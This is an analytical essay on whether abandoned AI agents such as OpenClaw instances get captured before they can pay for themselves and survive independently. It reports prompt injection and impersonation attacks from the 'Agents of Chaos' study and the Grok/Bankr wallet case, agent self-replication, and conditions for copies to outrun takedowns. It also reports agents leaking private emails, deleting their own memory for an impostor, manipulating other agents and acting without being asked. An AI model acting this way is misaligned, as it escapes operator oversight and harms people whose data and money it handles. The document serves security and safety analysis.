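# Whether abandoned AI agents are captured before they can act independently

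## Abandoned agents and what keeps them running

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and some context, carries out the action the model picks (such as sending an email or running a command), and returns the result so the model can pick the next action. The agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that set it up, pays for it and can instruct or stop it. Many agents run only while somebody is using them. Others run day and night on a rented server and keep going when the person who set them up loses interest or dies. An *abandoned agent* can still act, but no operator is watching it, instructing it or able to stop it.

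Abandoned agents come up in the debate about rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside anybody's control. If an abandoned agent could earn its running costs and move to a new server when it lost the old one, it would need no operator. According to the capture argument, this is less of a worry than it seems, because unattended servers, keys and domain names attract thieves. Somebody will probably take over an abandoned agent well before it can support itself, and it will then be a criminal's tool. The argument's claims about thieves, timing and what counts as control all depend on what an agent consists of and who pays for it.

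### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer or server. It is a good example to study because its code and manuals are public. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it came out in November 2025, has also gone by the names ClawdBot and Moltbot, and has spread quickly since its release.

An agent's language model normally runs on the machines of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agent reaches it over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The agent itself runs on the operator's host, which can be a laptop or a small rented server. In OpenClaw's guide to the rented setup, the operator rents a Linux machine, starts a long-running process called the Gateway, and keeps the settings and keys in a folder on the machine's disk so that they survive a restart.

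A handful of text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists a file for persona and tone, one for operating instructions, one for long-term memory and a dated log for each day. According to OpenClaw's runtime notes, the program copies the main files into the model's prompt when a session begins. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so these files provide nearly all of the agent's continuity. *Personality self-replicators*, which eggsyntax posted on the Alignment Forum in March 2026, estimates their size at about 50 KB. An operator, or anyone else who obtains the files, can move the agent by copying them to another machine and starting the Gateway there.

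OpenClaw stores keys and logins apart from these files, in a different folder on the same disk, and it advises operators who back up the text files to leave secrets out. A stranger who finds the backup therefore gets the agent's identity and memory without its access, while a stranger who gets into the host gets everything. The stock of credentials can also grow without the operator's help. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents at Northeastern University that needed email, installed the software for it, got it working and wrote down the steps so that the set-up would survive a reboot. When the email link later crashed, they logged in again at three in the morning without a request from anyone. (The agents apparently had a hand in writing that page, so a reader may want to discount it a little.)

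The last part is a timer. By default, OpenClaw starts a full model turn, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each heartbeat comes with a standing instruction to look at a checklist file and deal with anything that needs attention. This matters for abandoned agents because, according to OpenClaw's documentation, heartbeats run under the default settings even though their output is sent to nobody.

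Operators can also schedule specific jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, these jobs are stored in a database on the host and survive a restart, but they run only while the Gateway is running. Some are plain shell commands that don't use a model, so an agent that has run out of model credit would still run them on schedule. A failed model call counts as an error and can trigger a notice to a chat channel, but nobody reads the notice if the agent has been abandoned.

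### Who pays, and what a stranger could take

The parts have separate bills, and they fail in different ways. The table gives the usual case for an agent on a rented server.

| Part | Who pays | When payment stops | Could a stranger take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, through a key | The operator, by card or in advance | Model calls fail, but the host keeps running | Yes, by copying the key while the account has credit |
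| Host | The operator, usually as monthly rent | The provider shuts the machine down and the agent stops | Yes, by breaking in or finding an open control page while it runs |
| Text files | Nobody separately | They disappear with the host unless a backup exists | Yes, from the disk or the backup |
| Scheduler | Nobody separately | It stops with the host | Only together with the host |
| Domain name and mailbox | The operator, usually once a year | The registration ends and mail stops arriving | Yes, anyone can register the name once it is free again |
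| Chat and other outside accounts | Often nobody, since many are free | A free account can stay open for years | Yes, with the stored login or through the mailbox that resets it |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody, apart from a fee for each transaction | The balance stays where it is | Yes, by copying the key |

If an agent's bills simply go unpaid, a stranger can take over very little of it. The server's next customer normally gets an empty disk, and a model account with no credit left is worth almost nothing to a thief. The domain name is the exception, because it goes back on sale and whoever buys it can receive the agent's incoming mail. Taking over anything else requires a leak or a break-in, which for most of the parts has to happen while somebody is still paying.

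Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm DVULN, warned on Twitter/X that some OpenClaw operators leave their agent's web-based control page open to the internet. Krebs on Security relayed his warning. Anyone who visits a badly configured page can read the agent's full configuration file, including every API key, login token and signing key it uses. A cursory search turned up hundreds of such servers, but it didn't show how many still had an operator paying attention.

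An agent does not always stop when its operator stops paying. An OpenClaw job can list fallback models to use when the preferred one is unavailable, and the example in the documentation ends with a free model. eggsyntax notes that Hugging Face, Oracle Cloud and Render offer free hosting, and thinks it is good enough for a low-end agent. If an operator chose only free options, the abandoned agent would have almost no bills that could go unpaid.

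### An example agent

Suppose a hobbyist runs OpenClaw on a rented server to produce a small newsletter about used synthesisers. The agent searches listings, writes the issues, answers readers from a mailbox at its own domain and accepts tips into a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet holds a small sum, and its key is stored in a file on the server. The hobbyist prepaid $50 into an account with the model provider, pays the server rent by card every month and renews the domain once a year. Then the hobbyist never logs in again.

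How long the $50 lasts depends mostly on whether each heartbeat carries the full conversation history, a setting the hobbyist has probably never looked at. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 model turns a day. By OpenClaw's estimate, a turn uses roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that model companies bill for) with the full history, or 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts afresh. The daily total is therefore 4.8 million tokens with the history and 96,000 to 240,000 without it. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and ignoring the newsletter itself, the credit runs out after ten days with the history and after seven to seventeen months without it. OpenClaw carries the history by default, but an abandoned agent's credit may still last closer to the longer estimate, because heartbeats do not count as activity that keeps a session open, so the agent should stop carrying a long history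 once nobody writes to it.

The server runs until the card paying for it expires or the bank refuses a payment, the domain stays registered until its renewal date, and the wallet has no end date.

### Abandonment, dormancy, escape and release

A *dormant agent* is not running now but is still enabled and still holds working credentials. For example, if the hobbyist's server is switched off for a month, the scheduled jobs stay in the database, and the Gateway reschedules the overdue ones when it starts again. Unlike abandonment, dormancy does not depend on the agent's relation to people, so a dormant agent may or may not have an attentive operator. A *lapse* occurs when an agent stops because something it needs has run out, expired or broken.

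An operator who briefly loses control of an agent has not abandoned it either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Krebs on Security. She was still the operator because she could reach the machine. A hobbyist who has lost the login to a rented server has no such access to the agent running on it.

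Escape usually means that a model's weights, the huge files of numbers that make up the model, leave the control of the company that trained it. eggsyntax estimates that a large model takes up about a terabyte, while an agent's text files take up at most a megabyte or so. The text files are therefore easy to copy, though the copy still has to pay a model company for access to a model. The post gives a harmless example in which Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a second server, and the agent does so while she sleeps, using her login. Nothing has escaped at that point, but if Alice later forgot the second server, she would have an abandoned agent. eggsyntax credits RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, as the earliest work to draw attention to this way of spreading.

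Some people may also release an agent on purpose. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to release agents with their own wallets and minimal outside control, as open-ended experiments in the spirit of early Bitcoin. eggsyntax names a project called Automaton whose creator wants to do roughly this. A released agent can look just like an abandoned one, since both run with nobody in charge. But somebody who plans a release can remove the weak points beforehand, while a hobbyist who abandons an agent may have left its wallet key in a file.

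### What independence would take

An agent has reached *independence* when it can pay for its own running and replace a lost host without human help. Qu and colleagues, who have in mind among others an operator who "loses interest or disappears", break the way there into four levels:

- Level 1: the agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. Ending the process or revoking the credentials stops it.
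- Level 2: the agent holds its own funds, buys its own services and earns enough to cover them. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so whoever shuts that down disables the agent, however rich it is.
- Level 3: the agent rents new machines, moves its keys, instructions and memory there, and resumes work. It can then afford to lose any single host.
- Level 4: the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and keeps working when platforms or markets change.

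Independence corresponds to Level 3. The hobbyist's agent has a wallet but is still at Level 1, because the tips do not cover the bills.

Two inequalities mark the main steps. An agent pays its way when

$$E[R] \ge C_{op} = C_{inf} + C_{tool} + C_{cloud} + C_{tx} + C_{retry}.$$

$R$ is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and $E[R]$ is its expected value. $C_{op}$ is the total operating cost over the same period. It has five components: $C_{inf}$ for running the language model, $C_{tool}$ for outside tools and paid interfaces, $C_{cloud}$ for the server and storage, $C_{tx}$ for cryptocurrency transaction fees, and $C_{retry}$ for money wasted on failed attempts and retries.

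Because revenue fluctuates, an agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go broke if it has finite savings and no credit, like a gambler playing a fair game. To last, it must earn more than it spends on average, or have enough savings that running out would take a very long time. Qu and colleagues have their agent keep reserves for this reason, and they concede that nobody has yet shown sustained earning under realistic conditions.

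To outlast shutdowns, the agent's copies must also satisfy

$$\lambda_{spawn} > \lambda_{takedown}.$$

Here $\lambda_{spawn}$ is the rate at which new working copies come online, and $\lambda_{takedown}$ is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities shut copies down. As before, satisfying the inequality does not guarantee survival. In the simplest model, where each copy spawns and disappears independently of the others, a lineage that starts from one copy still dies out with probability $\lambda_{takedown}/\lambda_{spawn}$, which is one half if the spawn rate is twice the takedown rate.

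Real copies would not be independent, either. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which all copies draw on one wallet, or in which each pays a kind of tax to its developer. They expect these to appear before fully separate wallets because developers profit from them. If copies share a wallet, one stolen key could bankrupt them all. A copy that a thief has taken over may also stop working for the lineage, but $\lambda_{takedown}$ doesn't include it because it is still running. Using the inequality to judge the capture argument therefore requires adding the rate of such captures to the right-hand side.

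### The capture argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. An abandoned agent depends on resources that strangers can take: its domain, keys, server and accounts.
2. Strangers take such resources quickly.
3. Whoever takes them gains control of the agent.
4. This happens before the agent reaches independence.
5. So the danger that remains is human misuse of an AI agent, and hardly any of it is rogue AI.

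Neither Qu and colleagues nor eggsyntax puts these steps together, though both supply pieces. Qu and colleagues warn that outsiders can plant text that tricks an agent into leaking secrets or sending away its money, an attack known as prompt injection, and they count this as a threat to the agent's survival. They also argue, from the other side, that self-sovereignty would make an agent harder to expropriate. eggsyntax lists security flaws in agent software among the ways of shutting down a runaway agent, next to pressure on hosts, on model companies and on payment services, but is unsure how far flaws will help, since developers patch them quickly. That doubt has less force for abandoned agents. A patch protects only the machines that install it, and the hobbyist is out sailing. (An agent that maintains its own software, as the ones at Northeastern did, might install it anyway.)

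An ordinary agent like the hobbyist's does seem to depend on resources that strangers can take. It is less certain that they would take them quickly, because capture can't begin until something is exposed, and a well-configured server with private keys may expose nothing until the domain expires. By then the agent may already have stopped running because its bills went unpaid. In that case unpaid bills, rather than capture, would have prevented a rogue agent, and they would not stop an agent that somebody builds on free hosting and free models.

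Nor does taking an agent's resources necessarily mean controlling the agent. A thief who copies the hobbyist's model key and spends the $50 only makes the newsletter stop sooner, and one who empties the wallet leaves the newsletter running. A thief who gets into the host can rewrite the text files and give the agent a new job. Even then, misuse does not necessarily follow, because the thief may also lose interest.

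## What it means to capture an agent

Someone who takes an agent's resources does not always gain control of the agent, and a stranger who has taken nothing can sometimes get an agent to do what they want by sending it a message.

A *captor* is anyone who gains use or control of an abandoned agent or its resources without the operator's permission. *Capture* has three grades. *Draining* means spending an agent's money or compute, or copying its credentials, without directing the agent. *Steering* means getting the agent to follow the captor's instructions while it keeps running where it was. *Possession* means controlling the agent's host, files and accounts, so that the captor can rewrite, copy or stop it.

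| Grade | What the captor holds | What the agent goes on doing | Do the original goals survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining | A key, a balance or some computing time | The same work as before, until something runs out | Yes, for as long as the agent runs |
| Steering | A channel whose messages the agent acts on | Its old work, plus what the captor asks for | Usually, unless the captor gets the agent to rewrite its own instructions |
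| Possession | The host, with the files and logins on it | Whatever the captor decides, including nothing | Only if the captor leaves them alone |

The capture argument holds only if the captor takes possession of the agent, or comes close to it. A steered agent still pursues its old goals between the captor's messages, and a drained agent pursues them the whole time. Even a captor who possesses the agent doesn't control the language model, because the model company can close the account no matter who has the server.

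### The example agent, part by part

A stranger who registers the newsletter's lapsed domain receives any mail readers send to it and can publish any website under its name. But the agent's server, text files and model account work without the domain. The stranger gains control of the agent only if it takes instructions, code or password resets through the domain.

If the hobbyist told the agent to read a page on the newsletter's site every morning for story ideas, the new owner can rewrite that page to try to steer the agent. If a scheduled job downloads a script from the site and runs it, the new owner can run commands on the server, which is enough for possession. If the hobbyist opened the server account with an email address at the domain, the new owner can request a password reset from the hosting company and receive the email, though a second login step, such as a code on the hobbyist's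 phone, would block this. None of these methods works if the hobbyist used a personal Gmail address for everything and never pointed the agent at the newsletter's site.

After the domain lapses, the mail an agent receives depends on which server its mail program is set to use. If the mail is hosted by a separate provider, the agent keeps logging in to its old mailbox, where nothing new arrives. If the server's name is part of the lapsed domain, the agent may send its password to the new owner's machine, and the new owner can then send it any mail they like.

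A thief who copies the model key gains no control over the agent, but can spend from the same $50. The agent's heartbeats alone could take months to use up that money. A thief who spends $5 a day, or sells the key to someone who does, uses it up in under ten days. The model calls then fail and the newsletter stops, although the server stays up. If the hobbyist switched on automatic top-ups, the thief and the agent can both keep spending until the card fails.

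Copying the wallet key also counts as draining, but it doesn't stop this agent, because its bills are charged to the hobbyist's card. The same theft could shut down an agent at Qu and colleagues' Level 2, which pays for its server and model from its own funds.

Whoever controls the host possesses the agent running on it. OpenClaw's security guide tells operators to treat anyone who can modify the Gateway's files or settings as a trusted operator, so an intruder on the server has the same standing as the hobbyist who set it up. It would be sensible for the intruder to copy the whole agent to another machine, because the server's rent is still charged to the hobbyist's card. But the captor possesses only the copies on machines they control. If the agent had already copied itself to a second server, as Alice's did, that copy would keep running. An agent that has reached independence can replace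 a lost host, so breaking into one of its machines may not be enough to capture it.

Someone who finds only a backup of an agent's text files can use their own keys to start another agent with the same persona and memory. This doesn't count as capture, because the copy has an operator and the original keeps running unchanged.

A captor who takes over the agent's own chat account can post under the agent's name. The hobbyist's account is more useful to the captor, because the agent already follows orders that come from it.

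### Steering by message

Steering doesn't require taking any of these parts. OpenClaw's documentation warns that when several untrusted people can message an agent with tools, they share its authority to use those tools. The newsletter agent answers mail from readers, so any reader can try to steer it. (Strangers may be able to steer a dormant agent too, if an unsecured trigger lets them wake it.)

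*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had a rented virtual machine, an email account, access to a Discord server and unrestricted shell access. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their operators, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed private emails. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine. But the agents were not consistent. When a researcher asked two agents running the same model to move a file, one complied and the other refused, then warned the first that the request was social engineering.

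Impersonating Ash's operator, Chris, failed in one Discord channel and worked in another. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris". In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, found that it didn't match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name. At the impostor's request, it deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Not much of the original agent was left, but this was steering because the real Chris still had the virtual machine.

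Another researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a constitution for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When reminded to read it, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the text, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The new owner of a lapsed domain could influence an agent in a similar way if the agent still read a page there. But the researcher also had a chat channel for sending reminders and seeing Ash's refusals, which the domain's new owner might lack.

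Some of the attacks had no effect except to use up resources. After a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, the mail server stopped working. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for about an hour. This second test was also steering, because the researcher drained resources by telling the agents what to do.

An attentive operator can undo much of this. One researcher spent over an hour shaming Ash into promising to leave the chat server. Chris, Ash's operator, then told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. An abandoned agent has no operator to step in, and an operator who has been locked out may not be able to regain control. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real operator and to have lost his accounts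 to an impostor. Both refused to believe him. They were right, but they checked by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken. They also rejected the other proofs of identity he offered, so a real operator in that position would have had no way to win back their trust.

The study was exploratory and has no success rates that could apply to agents in general. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure, did not record every failed attempt, and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. Their results show that strangers can steer some agents with ordinary conversation, but not how often this would work on the hobbyist's agent.

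### The Bankr wallet

A case from May 2026 involved real money in a wallet created by Bankr, a service that moves cryptocurrency when somebody posts a command to its bot on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In a post on the incident, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr explained that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". The attacker never controlled the account and needed only one reply from it.

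According to BeInCrypto, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. The post has since disappeared, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the likely sequence from other posts. Grok translated the Morse code into English and published the result, which was an order to Bankr's bot to send tokens. The bot sent three billion tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time according to BeInCrypto and between $155,000 and $200,000 according to CryptoSlate. Bankr says that 80% of the money was returned. A group representing the token's holders says the attacker offered to return it only after they had found out who the attacker was.

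This was steering, because the transfer happened when Grok produced the text the attacker wanted. Money left a wallet, as it does in draining, but nobody copied a key. The attacker controlled Grok for only one reply. If a captor did the same to the newsletter agent, the tips would be gone and the agent would go back to writing about synthesisers.

Grok was not an abandoned agent, but its wallet was nearly abandoned, since nobody at xAI administered it, according to Bankr's founder. Bankless reports that in March 2025 a user had already prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) in trading fees, and that Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok. That block was lost when Bankr rewrote the bot, and Bankr has now added a stronger one. The companies an agent deals with may therefore still block a captor after the agent's operator has gone.

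Sometimes a stranger ends up with an agent's money without meaningfully steering the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that was asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. It sent the stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. Reports attribute the transfer to an error. The stranger had asked for less than a thousandth of that amount, so most of the loss was the agent's own mistake.

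### How far steering can go

Steering may be harder than these examples suggest. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline tests and ran agents based on five current models through them. For every model, the agents caused less harm in tests with planted instructions than in tests with no attacker, where they ran into an ordinary hazard such as a test suite connected to a live database.

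*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a smaller test of agents that operate a cryptocurrency wallet, in which six tasks contained planted instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell for one of them, a fake address for moving money between blockchains. The weaker Claude Haiku fell for the same one and, by its own report, tried to follow two more, which a safety filter blocked. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

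But a captor can try again, and on an abandoned agent no operator is reading the logs. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $n$ attempts works with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and twenty attempts, this comes to about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has just caught somebody lying may refuse everything else they ask. Ash did this in its original channel but started afresh in the new one, so changing channels may restore much of the captor's chance of success. A low success rate per message therefore protects an agent only modestly if strangers can write to it for months, and much better if it reads nothing from strangers.

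A captor who succeeds once can also make the effect last. In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents turned casual requests into background jobs with no end date. An agent with unrestricted shell access could go further and add the captor's login to its own host, which would turn steering into possession. OpenClaw has closed one related route. From version 2026.4.23, an agent can change only a narrow set of the Gateway's settings through its configuration commands, according to OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws. An abandoned agent on an older version doesn't have that protection. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also known as *ClawWorm*, showed on a controlled testbed that a hijacked agent can also hijack other agents it communicates with.

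### Three hard cases

Suppose someone re-registers the newsletter's domain, but the agent never contacts it. The newsletter's mail is with a separate provider, its accounts use the hobbyist's personal address, and the agent's instructions don't mention the website. The domain's new owner can fool the newsletter's readers and perhaps make some money from them. But the agent has lost no money, compute or credentials and follows no new instructions, so this fits none of the three grades. Counting re-registered domains would therefore overstate the number of captured agents, possibly by a lot. The agent could still be captured if it looks itself up on the web and reads what the new owner has put there.

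Two captors can also hold different parts of an agent. Suppose one has broken into the server and another has copied the model key and the wallet key. The first possesses the agent, because with control of the server they can supply a new model key when the old credit runs out. The second is only draining it and has no further hold once the balances reach zero.

It is less clear who is in charge when two captors steer the agent through different channels and neither has the server. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. Such an agent may do some of what each captor wants, carry on with the newsletter in between, and combine their instructions in ways that neither intended. Both have captured the agent, but nobody controls it in the sense that the capture argument requires.

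Finally, the agent may run on the captor's machine but ignore the captor's instructions. For example, a thief on the server might ask for phishing emails, and the model might refuse to write them. The thief still possesses the agent, because they can rewrite, copy or stop it without its cooperation. They can change its instruction files or connect it to a model that refuses less. If they have to replace both the files and the model, hardly anything of the original agent remains, and it would be more accurate to say they have replaced it than brought it under control. This makes little difference to the worry about rogue AI, since the old agent is gone from that machine either way.

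Whether the thief pays attention to the agent makes a difference. Somebody who breaks into the server to mine cryptocurrency may have no interest in the newsletter and leave the Gateway running. They could stop the agent at any moment, but until they do, it keeps sending out issues, answering readers and pursuing the goals the hobbyist gave it.

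## How fast expired and exposed resources are taken

The capture argument's second premise is that strangers quickly take an abandoned agent's resources. The best measurements record how soon someone re-registers a deleted domain name or tries a leaked key, often within seconds or minutes. But these times are measured from *exposure*, when a resource becomes available to strangers because someone released it, leaked it or left it open. An agent's operator may have been gone for months before a resource is exposed, and some resources are never exposed.

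The time from abandonment to takeover is therefore the wait until exposure plus the wait from exposure to takeover. If the hobbyist's domain becomes available eight months after the last login and somebody registers it one second later, the agent has still gone eight months without anyone controlling it.

### From expiry to deletion

A domain owner buys the name from a company called a registrar, which enters it in a master list kept by a registry (Verisign, for names ending in .com). When the paid term ends, the name usually goes through these stages:

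1. Grace period, up to 45 days. The registry automatically renews the name for a year, and the registrar can cancel within 45 days without owing the fee. The name may keep working during this time.
2. Redemption period, 30 days. The registrar has asked for deletion and the name is offline. The old owner can still recover it.
3. Pending deletion, five days. The name waits for the registry to remove it.
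4. Deletion. Anyone can register the name, and the first to ask gets it.

The 45-day figure comes from *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016). For the next two stages, *EPP Status Codes*, a guide from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, still gives 30 days and five days. The total of 80 days is a maximum. Registrars tend to cancel a little early to be sure of avoiding the fee, and Lauinger and colleagues saw re-registrations rise most steeply on days 78 and 79. A few registrars seem to cancel on the expiry date, which frees a name after about 35 days, but new owners had re-registered only 0.1% of expired .com names before day 40.

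Some domain names change hands without being deleted. GoDaddy's *Standard domain expiration timeline* gives the dates at one large registrar. If automatic renewal is on, GoDaddy tries to charge the owner's card on the expiry date and again 12 days later. The website and email stop working on day 5, and the name goes up for auction on day 26. The auctions end on day 43, according to GoDaddy's separate page on auctions, and a winner who pays typically has the name within another 15 days. If nobody wins, GoDaddy returns the name to the registry. The name would then become available to register around day 78, after another 35 days for redemption and pending deletion.

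The domain therefore goes out of service well before a stranger can own it. ICANN requires registrars in general, not just GoDaddy, to interrupt service for at least the last eight days in which the old owner can renew, if the name is deleted eight or more days after expiry. An agent that needs the domain for its mail or its instructions may break down during the interruption. An agent that only checks a web page there every morning will get errors or the registrar's parking page for some weeks, and then whatever the new owner publishes.

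The wait until exposure depends mostly on when the operator last paid. If the hobbyist pays for a year at a time, has automatic renewal turned off and disappears on a random day of the year, six months of the term remain on average. A stranger can get the name 43 to 78 days after the term ends, so the wait averages about seven to nine months. It can be much longer, because owners can register a name for up to ten years, and automatic renewal keeps an abandoned name registered for as long as the card works.

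### Why most names go in the first second or stay free

Lauinger and colleagues tracked expiring domain names under five endings, including .com and .org, from August 2015 to June 2016. They excluded names that had not really expired and other irregular cases. New owners had re-registered about 16.5% of the remaining names, which numbered about 6.5 million, by the end of that period.

That percentage is a little too low as an estimate of what happens over ten months, because names joined the sample throughout the first seven months and the researchers watched the last ones for only three. They corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for data in which some cases drop out of view before anything has happened to them. The estimated share of names still free $t$ days after expiry is

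$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of names re-registered on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were free and under observation just before. A name the researchers have stopped watching drops out of $n_i$ without counting as either taken or safe. The raw count for .com is 18%, and the corrected estimate is about 20% within 300 days of expiry. Four in five expired .com names were still free after most of a year.

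A later study by some of the same researchers, *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds* (Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, 2018), seems at first to conflict with the earlier work. It covered 4.6 million .com names due for deletion over eight weeks in early 2018. New owners re-registered 9.5% of them with a delay of zero seconds, and 13% within 24 hours.

The cause is a business called *drop-catching*, which means registering a domain name at the moment its old registration is deleted. Verisign publishes lists of names due for deletion in the next five days. Customers order the ones they want from a drop-catching service, which sends the registry many requests around the expected moment, most of which fail. Lauinger and colleagues found that, at one service, 99.3% of the names re-registered within a day of deletion had a delay of zero seconds.

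Buyers choose names before the names become available, so the speed of re-registration shows how hard they compete for names that somebody already wants. Of all deleted names, 87% were still free a day later. Of those re-registered within a day, about 73% were taken in the first second. The median wait is zero seconds for names taken within a day. For all expired .com names, it is more than 300 days, the longest period for which there is an estimate.

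The zero-second figure is partly inferred, because Verisign doesn't announce when it deletes each name. It deletes between 66,000 and 112,000 .com names a day, in a session that starts at 7 pm UTC and lasts about an hour. Lauinger and colleagues worked out that Verisign deletes names in the order their records were last updated. They then used the fastest re-registrations to estimate when each name was deleted, and measured every name's delay from that estimate. This is slightly circular, because 52% of the names re-registered on their deletion day helped to set the estimate, so their delay is zero by construction. The circularity probably matters little here, since neighbouring points on the estimated curve are nearly always three seconds apart or less, and a difference of three seconds wouldn't matter to an abandoned agent.

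The hobbyist's domain would probably be one of the less popular ones. In the 2016 study, .com names held for nine years or more were about three times as likely to get a new owner as names dropped after their first year, and an agent's domain will often be only a year or two old. Even at the average rate, early takeover is unlikely. About 10% of expired .com names get a new owner by day 80, and about 20% by day 300. If the share rises steadily between those days, and the hobbyist again disappears on a random day of a one-year term with automatic renewal off, the chance that somebody re-registers the name within a year of abandonment is about one in eight.

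This estimate leaves out auctions, because neither study could count names that pass to a new owner without being deleted. Those names are presumably among the more attractive ones. The 2016 study also ignored re-registrations that lasted less than six days, because speculators used to register names briefly to test how many visitors they got. The data are eight to eleven years old. If the market has become much more active since then, the share of names taken could have risen, though the fastest buyers could hardly have become faster.

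Not every re-registration leads to a capture. Lauinger and colleagues checked the re-registered names against Google's list of dangerous websites at least nine weeks later. Fewer than 0.5% of the names re-registered within a day of deletion were on the list. They call this result preliminary, and the list would miss a new owner who quietly read the old owner's mail.

### Leaked keys

A secret key does not become public on a set date, so to learn what happens when one is exposed, researchers plant keys where thieves will look. A *honeypot* is a decoy system that records who attacks it, and a *canary credential* is a decoy key that sends an alert when somebody tries it.

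*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, September 2026) describes a security researcher's small fleet of honeypots, web servers that handed out files containing what looked like working keys for Amazon's cloud. Over six days, machines rented from Google Cloud stole 53 sets of keys (53 in the post's summary, 52 in its body). On 29 August, one honeypot gave seventeen sets to a machine in Tokyo. Ten seconds later, the same machine tried nineteen times to use the cheapest language model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon refused every attempt because the decoy keys had no permissions.

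hrbrmstr gives the ten-second interval for only one other theft, on 3 September, by a machine in Brussels that doesn't appear in the honeypots' own logs. The post's summary describes the delay as following each theft, but the details support it for these two occasions. The thefts may also be the work of one person, since all the machines ran the same script. A second group took credentials from the same honeypots and tried to use them for sending email and text messages, with no apparent interest in models.

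Some evidence suggests that other thieves also use stolen keys quickly. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes five days of a similar decoy test in May 2026, in which six separate attack set-ups tried most of the Amazon keys they took less than 90 seconds after stealing them. Like the ten-second figure, this measures the time from theft to first use, not how long a key was exposed before a thief found it. hrbrmstr's honeypots appear to have created each set of credentials when a thief requested the file, in which case there was no earlier period to measure.

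A test by the security company Entro comes closer to measuring the full time from exposure to takeover. Cabra recounts in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that Entro's researchers posted real Amazon keys with restricted permissions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and after nine minutes in the fastest case. If the thieves behaved like those in the honeypot tests, they spent most of the 17 minutes finding the key.

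*LLMjacking* means using someone else's access to a language model without permission and at their expense. In Entro's test, one thief first asked Amazon how much the account was spending, apparently to judge what it was worth. Another made nine requests, from what looked like an ordinary web browser, to see which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run a model followed. The 17 minutes are therefore the time to the first probe, and a thief with an agent's model key might take longer to start spending its credit.

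Entro's test is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it seem. Cabra does not give the number of keys or the share that nobody tried to use, and Entro sells software for protecting keys. Still, the result is believable, because thieves in the decoy tests also used automated tools, and a program that watches new posts on GitHub can try a key as soon as it appears.

All these keys were for Amazon's cloud. The hobbyist's agent uses a key issued directly by a model company, and none of the three tests shows how quickly such a key is taken. Thieves do want these keys, since the script recorded by hrbrmstr's honeypots also requested programming assistants' settings files and OpenAI and Anthropic credential files. The script guessed likely addresses on a web server, so it could find a key in an OpenClaw folder only if something on the machine made the folder available on the web.

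### Keys that nobody leaks

Researchers expose planted keys on purpose, so these experiments measure only how quickly keys are taken after exposure. A key that never leaks can sit on a hobbyist's server until the credit runs out or the server disappears.

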